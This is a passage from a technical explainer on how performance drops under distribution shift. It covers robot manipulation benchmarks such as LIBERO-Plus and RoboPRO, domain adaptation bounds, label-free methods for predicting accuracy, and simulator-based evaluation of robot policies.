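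*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) attributes the difficulty of camera and starting-pose changes to geometry, because after such a change, similar interactions with an object can require quite different movement commands. A new wall colour is a covariate shift, since the arm should move exactly as before. Moving the camera is closer to concept shift, because a bowl that appears in the middle of the image is now at a different place on the table, so the old response to that part of the image is wrong. But the new viewpoint is usually clear from the rest of the image, such as the position of the robot's base or the table's edge, so one policy could handle both views if it had examples of both.

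Results from further training support this. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes and trained a version of the OpenVLA-OFT policy on them. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses. Because the policy had now trained on these kinds of change, the new scores no longer show how it copes with unfamiliar ones.

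A second camera also helps. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses an external camera and one on the robot's wrist, which stays fixed relative to the gripper when the external camera moves. With both cameras, it succeeded in 59.7% of episodes after a camera change, compared with 16.8% for a version with only the external one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external view, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. A high score after a camera or lighting change may therefore mean that the policy can rely on another view.

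### LIBERO-Plus scores in 2026

Newer policies do much better on LIBERO-Plus, but their scores on the original LIBERO tasks hardly predict their LIBERO-Plus scores. *ΔWAM* (2026) collects results for many of them, including π0.5 and two world-action models, Cosmos Policy and Fast-WAM, which learn to predict future video as well as movements. The other two rows come from Yang and colleagues. All figures are success rates in percent for policies that were not trained on the LIBERO-Plus changes.

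| Policy | Original LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus total | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 85.7 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 82.2 | 75.8 | 63.3 | 96.5 | 88.9 | 92.7 | 82.2 | 81.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 79.5 |
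| Leap-VLA | 96.3 | 69.2 | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 55.6 | 82.6 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 51.5 | 16.4 | 44.5 | 78.2 | 53.7 | 37.7 | 60.7 | 68.9 |

The five policies score within 2.2 points of one another on the original tasks, but the best and worst are more than 34 points apart on the altered ones. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a similar fall for another recent policy, ABot-M0, from 96.75% to 80.03%.

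OpenVLA-OFT and Leap-VLA have nearly the same total but opposite weaknesses. If a factory's cameras and the arm's starting pose are fixed, and only the lighting and background change, equally often, then averaging those two columns gives success rates of 91% for OpenVLA-OFT and 55% for Leap-VLA. This is the same importance weighting as before, applied to kinds of change instead of kinds of junction. The published totals use the mix of changes the benchmark's designers chose, so they don't estimate success in any particular workplace.

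*ΔWAM* also reports a total of 87.8% for its own policy, which would be the highest here, but either that total or one of its factor scores must be wrong. It reports 60.9% for camera changes, 96.2% for starting pose, 91.2% for instructions, 86.8% for lighting, 94.1% for background, 96.4% for noise and 58.4% for layout. *DIVA* (2026) lists how many of the benchmark's 10,030 variants belong to four of these factors. With those counts, the total could be 87.8% only if fewer than 300 variants change the layout. Other policies' scores imply that about 1,500 do, which would put the total near 83%, below π0.5's.

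The scores also vary between runs of the same model. *ΔWAM* lists π0 twice and labels the second entry a rerun. The camera score rises from 13.8% in the first entry to 61.0% in the second, and the starting-pose score rises from 6.0% to 40.8%. With differences this large, it is risky to attribute a gap of 10 or 20 points between policies to their design.

A policy's strengths on one set of tasks may not carry over to others. RoboTwin 2.0-Plus applies the same seven kinds of change to tasks for two-armed robots, and π0.5 scores 78.4% on the original tasks and 58.6% on the altered ones. Its success rate is 49.6% with new lighting and 27.6% with new starting poses, compared with 96.9% and 77.5% on LIBERO-Plus. So π0.5 can be called robust to lighting only for particular tasks and training data.

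### Scores that stay the same because the instruction has no effect

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared π0.5 with ACT (Action Chunking Transformers), a much smaller policy with no robot pretraining, on 28 simulated tasks, 16 for one arm and 12 for two. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations per task in unaltered scenes, and the tests ran 200 episodes for every combination of task and change.

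Their results mix percentage points with relative changes, so the last column gives the measure used in each row.

| Condition | ACT, one arm | ACT, two arms | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 29.2 | 44.5 | 21.2 | 12.6 | Success rate, % |
| Visual changes, average | −28.6 | −29.1 | −7.7 | −9.9 | Not stated |
| Paraphrased instruction | −0.3 | −0.6 | −19.2 | −24.0 | Percentage points |
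| Paraphrased instruction | – | – | – | −63.6 | Relative, % |
| No instruction | – | – | – | −72.2 | Relative, % |
| Instruction for another task | – | – | – | −87.8 | Relative, % |
| Random English words | – | – | – | −91.2 | Relative, % |
| Object sizes and positions, average | −11.2 | −18.2 | −10.1 | −4.1 | Relative, % |
| Object positions only | −21.8 | −40.9 | −12.9 | −51.4 | Probably relative, % |

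Morgan and colleagues write both paraphrase results for the two-armed π0.5 with a percent sign. The smaller result matches their chart of unnormalised changes, so it is in percentage points. The 51.4% fall for new object positions is almost certainly relative, because the policy's average success rate started at only 12.6%.

Averaging over different kinds of change can hide large drops in performance. When objects start in new positions, the success rate of π0.5 on a two-armed robot roughly halves, but across size and position changes it falls by an average of only 4.1%. Making an object larger often makes the task easier (a bigger banana is easier to scoop), and those gains cancel most of the loss from the new positions.

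ACT's success rate hardly changes when it is given a paraphrased instruction, an instruction for another task, random words or no instruction. Morgan and colleagues suggest that ACT ignores the instruction, which is by far the most likely explanation for its apparent robustness to language. If each task has its own objects, the policy can identify the task from the images alone.

π0.5's larger falls are partly a good sign. If the evaluator still scores the original task after giving an instruction for another one, a policy that does as it is told should fail. With random words or no instruction, no movement is clearly right. The paraphrase is the only one of the four tests in which a perfect policy would keep its score, so the 24-point fall there is a real weakness.

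Fei and colleagues found the same problem in OpenVLA-OFT, whose score had barely changed when they reworded instructions. When they left the instruction blank, the policy did about as well as before on one group of tasks, and its success fell significantly only on the group of long tasks. They also asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and success dropped almost to zero, often because the robot went for the original object. Zhou and colleagues replaced a policy's instruction with a string of random letters, and its movements barely changed.

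A convincing language test therefore needs at least two achievable instructions for the same scene. The new-goal column in the LIBERO-PRO results comes from such a test. Leap-VLA scores only 20.4% on it, but π0.5 scores 0.8%, despite doing better than Leap-VLA on reworded instructions.

Policies can also fail when an instruction cannot be carried out. When Yang and colleagues asked their policy for objects that were not in the scene, it kept handling whatever was there. It had trained only on successful demonstrations, so it had no examples in which the right response was to do nothing. They added 240 episodes with mismatched instructions and no movement, but the robot still moved in about 41% of frames. When they also trained the model to judge in writing whether the instruction fitted the scene, that figure fell to 0%, and the policy still completed all 20 attempts at achievable tasks.

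### Clutter and collisions

An ordinary success rate counts a run as a success even if the robot knocks over a bottle while completing its task. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) therefore also records collisions. The benchmark has 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in four furnished simulated rooms: an office, a study and two kitchens. Its cluttered scenes add 6 to 15 objects in the space that the arm passes through during a demonstration, so the policy has to steer around them.

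A collision means that an object unrelated to the task moved by more than 1 centimetre or turned by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or that the robot kept pressing on furniture with more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. The figures are percentages of episodes.

| Policy | Success, clean | Success, cluttered | Success without collision, clean | Success without collision, cluttered | Any collision, clean | Any collision, cluttered |
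|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70 | 61 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 32 |
| π0 | 60 | 47 | 56 | 33 | 15 | 45 |
| X-VLA | 50 | 40 | 47 | 28 | 9 | 39 |

Clutter lowers π0.5's success rate by 9 percentage points and its rate of success without a collision by 18. About a fifth of its successes in cluttered scenes include a collision, compared with about 30% for π0 and X-VLA, another vision-language-action model. Six extra objects are enough to cause most of the decline, and increasing the number to 15 makes little further difference.

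Half of the demonstrations used to train these policies came from cluttered scenes. Li and colleagues also trained π0.5 on clean scenes alone and tested it on 12 tasks of medium difficulty. It succeeded in 71.2% of clean episodes and 23.8% of cluttered ones, a fall of 47 points. When it trained on the same number of demonstrations, split evenly between clean and cluttered scenes, it succeeded in 77.9% and 50.2%, a fall of 28 points. The 47-point fall is a better estimate of how much performance drops when a robot first encounters clutter than the smaller falls in the table, which show the drop that remains after training on cluttered scenes.

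Other changes mattered much less on these 12 tasks. Rewording the instruction lowered success by 6 to 8 points, while unfamiliar objects and textures hardly affected it. Success rose slightly under visual changes, which may be partly chance. Those changes were limited to lighting, blur and image shifts of up to five pixels. They did not include a new camera viewpoint, which was the most damaging change in LIBERO-Plus. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that current policies are more sensitive to how people phrase an instruction than to what the camera sees.

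### Realistic and artificial changes

Some of these changes happen to every working robot. People move objects, leave clutter, switch lights on and phrase requests differently. A camera can shift slightly when someone bumps it, and Li and colleagues chose their five-pixel shifts to imitate vibration. An arm may also start a job in the position where it finished the last one.

A camera that moves 75 degrees around the table is less typical. This could happen when a company installs the same policy on a differently arranged workstation, but the installer would know about the change and could collect new demonstrations. Black images, random words and strings of letters are artificial tests of which inputs a policy depends on, so a fall in success under them is weak evidence of how the robot would perform at work.

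Even realistic changes can reduce a policy's performance more on a real robot than in a simulator. *ΔWAM* reports trials of π0.5 on a real arm with a dexterous hand. In a task that involved moving ingredients, its average progress score fell from 0.73 under normal conditions to 0.53 under red light, 0.10 under green light and 0.10 with a new background. Each score averages only three trials, so the exact values are unreliable, but they give reason not to treat the 96.9% for lighting in LIBERO-Plus as a general result.

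A new workplace also changes several factors at once, which tests of one factor at a time leave out. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT. Let s₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁ and s₂ the rates with each change alone, and s₁₂ the rate with both. If each change removed the same fraction of successes whether or not the other was present, then

s₁₂ = s₁ × s₂ / s₀.

OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% with no change, 59.7% with a changed camera and 77.1% with a changed layout. Multiplying the two lower scores and dividing by the first predicts a score of 47.4% when both change. Fei and colleagues calculated a covariance that is negative exactly when the true rate is below this prediction, and found it consistently negative across the pairs of changes they tried. Combining results from separate tests in this way would therefore overestimate success in a place where several things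 differ.

### A new home

For a household robot, the equivalent of a new city is a home it has never worked in, where the furniture, objects, lighting and layout all differ at once. RoboPRO's policies trained in all four of its simulated furnished rooms, so their scores are closer to those of a driving planner trained on both Boston and Singapore than to those of one tested in a new city. To imitate a move to a new home, researchers would have to leave one room out of the training data and test the policy there.

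## Can the drop be predicted from unlabelled data?

A company can cheaply record camera footage in a new city or somebody's kitchen long before it lets a robot act there. Labels, the correct answers that people add by marking each lane or pedestrian, are expensive, and without them nobody can count the system's mistakes directly. Researchers have therefore tried to predict the drop in performance from unlabelled recordings of the new place and labelled recordings of the old one. Their estimates are sometimes accurate to within a few percentage points, but they always depend on an assumption about the shift that unlabelled data can't confirm.

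In this research the place where a system was trained is the source, and the new place is the target.

### What a distance can guarantee

When only the mix of situations changes, the total variation distance limits how far an overall score between 0 and 1 can move. The exact fall is

fall = total variation × (average score in situations that became rarer − average score in situations that became more common),

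where each average gives more weight to the situations whose frequency changed most. In the example with two kinds of junction, signals became rarer and roundabouts more common, so the fall is 0.4 × (0.99 − 0.80) = 0.076, the same 7.6 points as before. To fall by the full 0.4, a system would have to succeed at every signal and fail at every roundabout. Few systems are that lopsided, so the guarantee is usually far too pessimistic.

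Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that also covers changes in the correct answers. It applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a pedestrian on the crossing:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ.

The source error is how often the trained model is wrong in the place where it was trained. The divergence depends on the class of models, for example all networks of a certain design. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of cases in the source and some share in the target. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two shares, over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can achieve. It is large if no model in the class works well in both places.

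The proof compares the trained model, h, with the best joint model, h*. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target exceeds their rate in the source by at most half the divergence. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most the sum of its source error, the source and target errors of h*, and half the divergence.

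If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 0.10 and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 19%. This assumes the true values are known, but an engineer has only samples. To allow for this, Ben-David and colleagues add the term 4√((2d log 2m + log(2/δ))/m). Here m is the number of unlabelled cases from each place, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class of models can label in every possible way. With 100,000 cases from each place, a 5% chance of failure and a d of only 10, the term is about 0.20, which raises the bound from 19% to 39%. With a d of 1,000, the term is nearly 2, so the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. Large neural networks generally have a far higher d.

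### Why a measured distance falls short of a guarantee

A classifier test gives only a lower limit on the distance, but guaranteeing a success rate requires an upper limit. Lu and colleagues estimated a total variation of 0.330 between two regions. If that were the exact distance, and only the mix changed, a system that succeeds 97% of the time in the first region would succeed at least 64% of the time in the second. But the true distance could be 0.5 or 0.8, so the estimate doesn't rule out a success rate below 64%.

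More data does not always solve this, because, as Ben-David and colleagues note, nobody can accurately estimate total variation from finite samples if the distributions may take any form. Partly for this reason, they measure divergence only through the disagreements of a limited class of models. This distance is measurable in principle, but finding the best classifier in most useful classes takes too much computation, so in practice they approximate it.

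Limiting the class also leaves λ, which includes error on the target. Measuring λ requires target labels, which the engineer hoped to do without. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small when adaptation is worth attempting. That is reasonable for recognising pedestrians in two cities, but much less so for choosing which side of the road to drive on.

### Large harmless shifts and small harmful ones

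Suppose two cities have identical roads and traffic, but one is built of brick and the other of glass. A classifier can tell almost perfectly which city a camera image came from, so the total variation between the two sets of images is close to 1. The guarantee then allows any drop in performance, even though a planner that ignores the buildings will drive equally well in both cities.

The move from New York to California described earlier comes close to this. Koh and colleagues measured 87.9% accuracy for their object-recognition network in New York and 86.9% in California. In a second test, a network trained on a mix of daytime and non-daytime images scored 87.1% on a similar mix and 89.7% on non-daytime images alone. Accuracy rose even though the images looked very different to a human. Koh and colleagues suspect that the task was easy, since a network may detect tail lights at night even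 if it couldn't draw an accurate box around the car.

Two cities could look exactly alike even if only one forbids turning on a red light, provided it has no signs saying so. The distance between their camera images would be zero. If 8% of junction approaches involve such a turn, a policy that is always right in one city will be wrong 8% of the time in the other. In the bound, this error appears in λ, which must be at least 8% because any single policy that sees only the image will make those mistakes in one city or the other. A long recording might contain a clue, since other cars would wait at the red light, but a comparison of single images would miss it.

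A small measured distance can be misleading even when the labelling rule stays the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with points on a line. The source is the odd-numbered points, where the correct answer is always "no", and the target is the even-numbered points, where it is always "yes". Each point has only one correct answer, so this is covariate shift. The models can only split the line at one place, answering "yes" to the left and "no" to the right.

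Two such models disagree on a single stretch of the line. Any stretch contains almost the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so the measured divergence is close to zero. With 1,000 points of each kind, the shares differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. But a model trained on the source will answer "no" everywhere and be wrong about every target case. The same could happen between two cities if the right action depended on a small detail that this class of models couldn't detect, such as the colour of a kerb marking.

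### Reconstruction error as a warning sign

A distance with no guarantee could still be useful if, in practice, larger distances went with larger drops in performance. *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception* (Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues, 2020) tested this on segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a driving image as road, car, pedestrian and so on.

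Löhdefink and colleagues trained a second network, an autoencoder, on the same images. An autoencoder compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and it needs no labels because the original image is the correct answer. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar images less faithfully. They measured the quality of each reconstruction in decibels, made separate histograms for the training images and the new images, and used the Wasserstein distance between the histograms as the measure of domain mismatch.

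The images came from Cityscapes (several German cities), BDD (the United States) and KITTI (one German city and its surroundings). The last column shows how far segmentation overlap, a score out of 100, fell below its value on the training images.

| Trained on | Tested on | Mismatch (dB) | Fall in overlap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes, held out | 1.31 | 14.5 |
| Cityscapes | BDD, training images | 8.53 | 58.1 |
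| Cityscapes | BDD, validation images | 8.29 | 54.5 |
| Cityscapes | KITTI | 9.41 | 30.1 |
| BDD | BDD, held out | 0.51 | 4.8 |
| BDD | Cityscapes, training images | 0.68 | 8.3 |
| BDD | Cityscapes, validation images | 0.74 | 9.9 |
| BDD | KITTI | 3.77 | 9.7 |

For the network trained on Cityscapes, KITTI had the largest mismatch but only about half the loss of BDD. KITTI images have an unusual shape and resolution, which may have affected the autoencoder more than the segmentation network. For the network trained on BDD, KITTI's mismatch was five times that of the Cityscapes validation images, but the losses were almost equal.

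Löhdefink and colleagues report a strong rank correlation between mismatch and loss, with Kendall's τ at 0.6 for Cityscapes and 0.8 for BDD, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Both figures include the training images, which have zero mismatch and zero loss by definition. Without them, τ falls to 0.33 and 0.67. Each of these values is based on four test sets, two of which come from the same collection, so they are weak evidence for a general link.

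The mismatch did depend on the direction of the move. It was over 8 dB from Cityscapes to BDD and under 1 dB the other way, and the losses were similarly unequal. BDD's images are probably varied enough for both networks trained on them to cope with German streets. An autoencoder trained on the same images as the driving system may therefore be a better guide than a symmetric distance, which is the same in both directions.

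They also propose a cut-off at twice the mismatch of held-out images from home. Below it, they expect collections with larger mismatches to have larger losses. Above it, they treat the images as outside the training conditions, without ranking them. For the Cityscapes network, the cut-off is 2.62 dB, and every other collection in the study is above it. An engineer could then use the mismatch as a warning, but not to predict whether the loss will be 30 points or 58.

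More recent research uses stronger representations. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) passes each image through a large pretrained network, such as CLIP or DINOv2, and models how densely the training images fill each part of the resulting space. An image in a sparse region counts as unfamiliar. When unfamiliar images were removed from its input, a segmentation network performed notably better on the rest, and better still with a stricter filter, so unfamiliar images do tend to have more errors. The method ranks images by risk, which is useful for deciding when a car should slow down or ask for help, but it doesn't estimate how much performance will fall in a new city.

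### Counting low-confidence cases

Other methods use the model's own output. A classifier typically gives each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. If confidence were always accurate, its average would equal the model's accuracy, and nobody would need labels to measure it. But models are often overconfident, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence, which needs only the order of the confidence values. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes on 2,000 labelled cases from its home city, an error of 5%. An engineer sorts those cases by confidence and sets a threshold so that exactly 100 fall below it. In the new city, 1,200 of 10,000 unlabelled cases fall below the same threshold, so the predicted error is 12%.

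The method works only if the number of cases below the threshold still matches the number of errors after the move. They don't have to be the same cases. In the city that bans turning on red, the images and therefore the confidence values would be the same as at home, so the predicted error would stay at 5%, however many illegal turns the policy made.

Garg and colleagues compared several methods on image collections. The figures are the average difference between predicted and actual accuracy, in percentage points, after a standard correction for overconfidence. The second method trains two models that differ only in their random starting conditions, and its predicted error is the share of cases on which they disagree.

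| Test | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, familiar kinds | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Non-living things, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

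Thresholded confidence is clearly the best of the three methods, but its error grows when a network learns a broad category from some types of object and is tested on others. For example, it might learn "vehicle" from cars and buses and then be shown a tuk-tuk. A new city is likely to contain some unfamiliar types, so the 0.8 for ImageNet is a poor guide to how well the method would work there.

Garg and colleagues also use a simple model with two features to explain when the method works. One feature always determines the correct answer, and the other tends to go with that answer in the training data. If that tendency weakens in the target data, accuracy falls, and thresholded confidence predicts the new accuracy correctly. But if the range of the reliable feature shrinks, the method predicts too high an accuracy.

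Prediction is harder for driving systems because most of their outputs are not a choice from a fixed list. In *LanePerf*, Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025) adapted five of these methods to lane detection, including thresholded confidence and a distance between features. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector reports lanes that don't exist or misses lanes that do. The adapted confidence methods average over the lanes that the detector reports. A missed lane has no confidence value, so a detector that finds only half the lanes, with high confidence in each, will look as good as before. If it reports no lanes in an image, there may be none, or it may have missed them all.

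To deal with this, Wu and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the F1 score from features of the whole image and of any reported lanes. On the OpenLane dataset, with changes of scene, weather and time of day, its predictions were off by 0.117 on average, and all five adapted methods did worse. That error is too large for deciding whether a detector is safe to use. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.727 with the true scores, so they would be more useful for choosing which conditions to label first.

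### Accuracy and agreement on a line

If many models have been tested in both places, their results may help predict how accurate another model will be in the new one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained over 3,000 models of many designs and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. After a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line for many pairs of datasets. This line was usually well below the line of equal accuracy, so models did worse on the shifted data, but by an amount that could be predicted from their accuracy on familiar data.

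This pattern, accuracy-on-the-line, is much more precise than the distance bounds, but finding the line requires labelled target data. Agreement, the share of cases on which two models give the same answer, can be measured without labels because it doesn't matter whether the answer is right. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that when accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks follows one too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. An engineer can therefore train several networks, find the line from their agreement in the two places, and use it to estimate target accuracy from home accuracy.

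On one satellite image dataset, the agreement line has a slope of 0.954 and a constant of −0.121 on the transformed scale. A model with 60% accuracy at home has a transformed value of 0.253. The line converts this to 0.121, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 54.8% on the new data. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 53.1%. This simple conversion is less accurate on CIFAR-10.2, a set of small photographs. For a model with 95% accuracy at home, the agreement line gives 87.6%, while the accuracy line gives 83.6%. Baek and colleagues report that their full procedure had an average error of 2 percentage points or less on the datasets where the pattern holds.

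R² measures how closely the points follow a line, with 1 for a perfect fit:

| Shift | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| ImageNetV2, newly collected photographs | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras at new sites | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 |

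The two weakest fits are for moves to places absent from the training data. The satellite test uses images from later years, but its regions also appear in the training data. On the tissue slides, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Two examples can't establish a rule, but moving to a new city is more like moving to a new hospital than like testing on a second batch of similar photographs.

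An engineer can check without labels whether the agreement line is weak, and a weak line is a sign that the prediction shouldn't be trusted. This is an advantage over thresholded confidence, which gives a number with no indication of whether to believe it. The check can still fail, because the match between the agreement and accuracy lines is only an observed regularity. A changed traffic rule would break it, since the networks could all make the same illegal turn and so agree while being wrong.

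The driving and robot results described earlier don't follow a line. Two of the planners that Naeinian and colleagues trained in Boston had fairly similar errors there, but one had about six times the other's error in Singapore. Robot policies with almost equal scores on the original LIBERO tasks scored very differently on the altered ones. Neither comparison is a full test of accuracy-on-the-line, because each involves only a few systems and their pretraining differs. Miller and colleagues found that pretrained models sometimes follow a line of their own. But companies choose between systems like these, and the systems' home scores were a bad guide to which would perform best under new conditions.

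For planners, agreement would also need a threshold for how close two planned paths must be to count as agreeing, since they are never identical. A deeper problem is that footage from a human-driven car shows only the situations the human got into. In closed-loop driving, the policy may drift into different ones, and an estimate based on the human's footage can't include the mistakes it would make there.

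### Two explanations for the same unlabelled data

Garg and colleagues prove that this dependence on assumptions is unavoidable. Even with unlimited labelled data from the source and unlimited unlabelled data from the target, nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target unless some assumption determines the correct labels there. If two different sets of correct labels are possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than the other, and the unlabelled data fit both equally well.

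A simple pedestrian detector shows how much this can matter. It never gives a false alarm but misses 20% of pedestrians. At home, half of all crossings have a pedestrian, so the detector reports one at 40% of crossings and is wrong at 10%. In a new city, it reports a pedestrian at only 16% of crossings. There are at least two possible explanations:

1. Pedestrians are less common, and the detector still misses 20% of them. They must then be present at 20% of crossings, and the detector is wrong at 4%.
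2. Each report, or lack of one, means what it did at home. One in six crossings without a report had a pedestrian there (10 out of every 60). The same share of the 84% without a report in the new city gives an error of 14%.

Statisticians call the first case label shift, because the frequency of each label changes while the appearance of the examples with that label stays the same. The second is covariate shift. Importance weighting can estimate the error correctly in either case, but the two need different weights. The wrong weights would give an estimate of 4% when the true error is 14%, or the reverse. If the detector has become worse at recognising pedestrians, the error could be above 14%.

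Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove a similar limit for learning. Without labels from the target, no method is guaranteed to learn a good model for it if the only assumptions are covariate shift and a small measured divergence. The same is true if the only assumptions are covariate shift and the existence of a model that works in both places. They also show that reweighting the training data to resemble the target can greatly improve results in one problem and greatly worsen them in another, even though the training data look the same in both.

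Researchers can therefore improve these estimates, but they can't remove the need for an assumption. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) states that its method for image classifiers deals with covariate shift and an unchanged set of categories. An engineer can often judge from outside knowledge whether that is reasonable. For a move to Singapore, for example, they can read the public traffic code, which takes less effort than comparing a million images.

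### What a few labelled cases add

Labelling a small random sample of target cases gives an estimate of the drop without assuming any particular kind of shift. In the pedestrian example, 200 labelled crossings would contain about 8 errors under the first explanation and 28 under the second, so the sample would almost certainly show which was closer to the truth.

If a model gets 12 of 100 labelled cases wrong, the 95% interval for its true error is 6% to 20%. With 48 errors in 400 cases, the interval narrows to about 9% to 16%. These ranges are wide, but estimates from unlabelled data are often less accurate. Accuracy measured on 100 random cases is off by at most 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11.4 and 18.3 points for thresholded confidence on new kinds of thing. The sample has to be random, because engineers who label only the images that look difficult will overestimate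 the error.

The same labels can help with training. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse a learner that gives weight α to its error on a few target cases and 1 − α to its error on many source cases. The difference between this combined error and the true target error is at most (1 − α) × (½ × divergence + λ), so the divergence between the places matters less as α rises. But a high α means relying on a small and noisy sample. In their experiments on classifying reviews as positive or negative, an intermediate α did better than using either set alone or counting every case equally. An engineer who trains on the labelled target cases needs a separate set to measure the result.

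Small samples are enough to measure common errors, such as missed lanes, but not rare ones. A system that fails in 3% of cases has about a one in twenty chance of having no failures in a sample of 100, and serious crashes are far rarer than such failures.

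## How can robustness be tested with simulators, edited images and a few real trials?

A robot has to act before its success can be scored, so labelled photographs of a new kitchen are not enough to measure its success rate there. Each real trial takes time, and someone has to reset the scene and record the result. Most studies report a success rate from only 20 to 40 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). Researchers therefore supplement real trials with simulated runs, edited photographs and generated video. These methods often rank policies or conditions well, but they predict the actual success rate less well.

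### What 20 trials can show

Suppose a policy succeeds in 16 of 20 trials in the lab. The Wilson method, a standard formula for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 92% for its true success rate. If the policy then succeeds in 12 of 20 trials in a new kitchen, the observed drop is 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the true change runs from a gain of 8 points to a drop of 44.

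A team would need about 290 trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 70%. Testing a single policy in 12 altered conditions and one ordinary one would therefore take nearly 3,800 trials.

### Simulators matched to a real scene

Most of the robot benchmarks described earlier used simulation for both training and testing. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, instead took policies trained on real robots and tested them in SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real scenes. They argue that a copy doesn't have to be exact, as long as the policies that do better in it also do better on the real robot.

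The simulated copy has to match the real setup in two respects. The same command must move the simulated arm in the same way as the real one, so Li and colleagues replay recorded commands and adjust the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the gripper follows the recorded path. When they copied the settings of the real controller instead, the simulated arm missed a can it should have picked up. The images must also look alike, so they paste a photograph of the real background behind the simulated robot and copy real colours and textures onto the arm and objects.

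They measure agreement with hardware in two ways. The Pearson correlation, r, shows how closely the simulated and real success rates follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit. It ignores the absolute level, so a simulator that halved every success rate would still have an r of 1. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) penalises ranking errors more when the policies' real success rates are further apart. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate from any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, or zero if there is none, and then averages these values. If three policies really succeed 80%, 75% and 40% of the time, a simulator that swaps the first two has an MMRV of 0.03, and one that swaps the last two has an MMRV of 0.23.

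The results for six policies, averaged over three kinds of task, were:

| Method of ranking policies | Pearson r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out demonstrations | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| Simulator with randomly varied appearance | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| Simulator matched to the real scene | 0.924 | 0.056 |

Error on held-out demonstrations is an open-loop measure, and its poor results agree with the driving results described earlier. Partial visual matching can be worse than none. On the drawer tasks, MMRV was 0.087 with no matching and 0.142 when the background and drawer matched but the arm didn't. It fell to 0.050 only when all three matched.

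SIMPLER also predicted which distribution shifts would hurt. Moving the camera or changing the table's texture lowered performance the most, both in simulation and on hardware. New patterned tabletops lowered it by 24% in the simulator and 25% on the real robot, while plain new colours lowered it by 2% and 4%. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was also very sensitive to the colours of the robot arm, which nobody had tested on hardware. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base again did worse than a policy that had been less sensitive in simulation.

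A pasted background works only for a fixed camera, and many newer policies also use a camera on the robot's moving wrist. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore rebuilds the scene in three dimensions. A user films the scene for two to five minutes, and software turns the video into many small coloured disks that together look like the scene from any angle. The software also extracts solid surfaces so that a physics engine can calculate what happens when objects touch. A new scene typically takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

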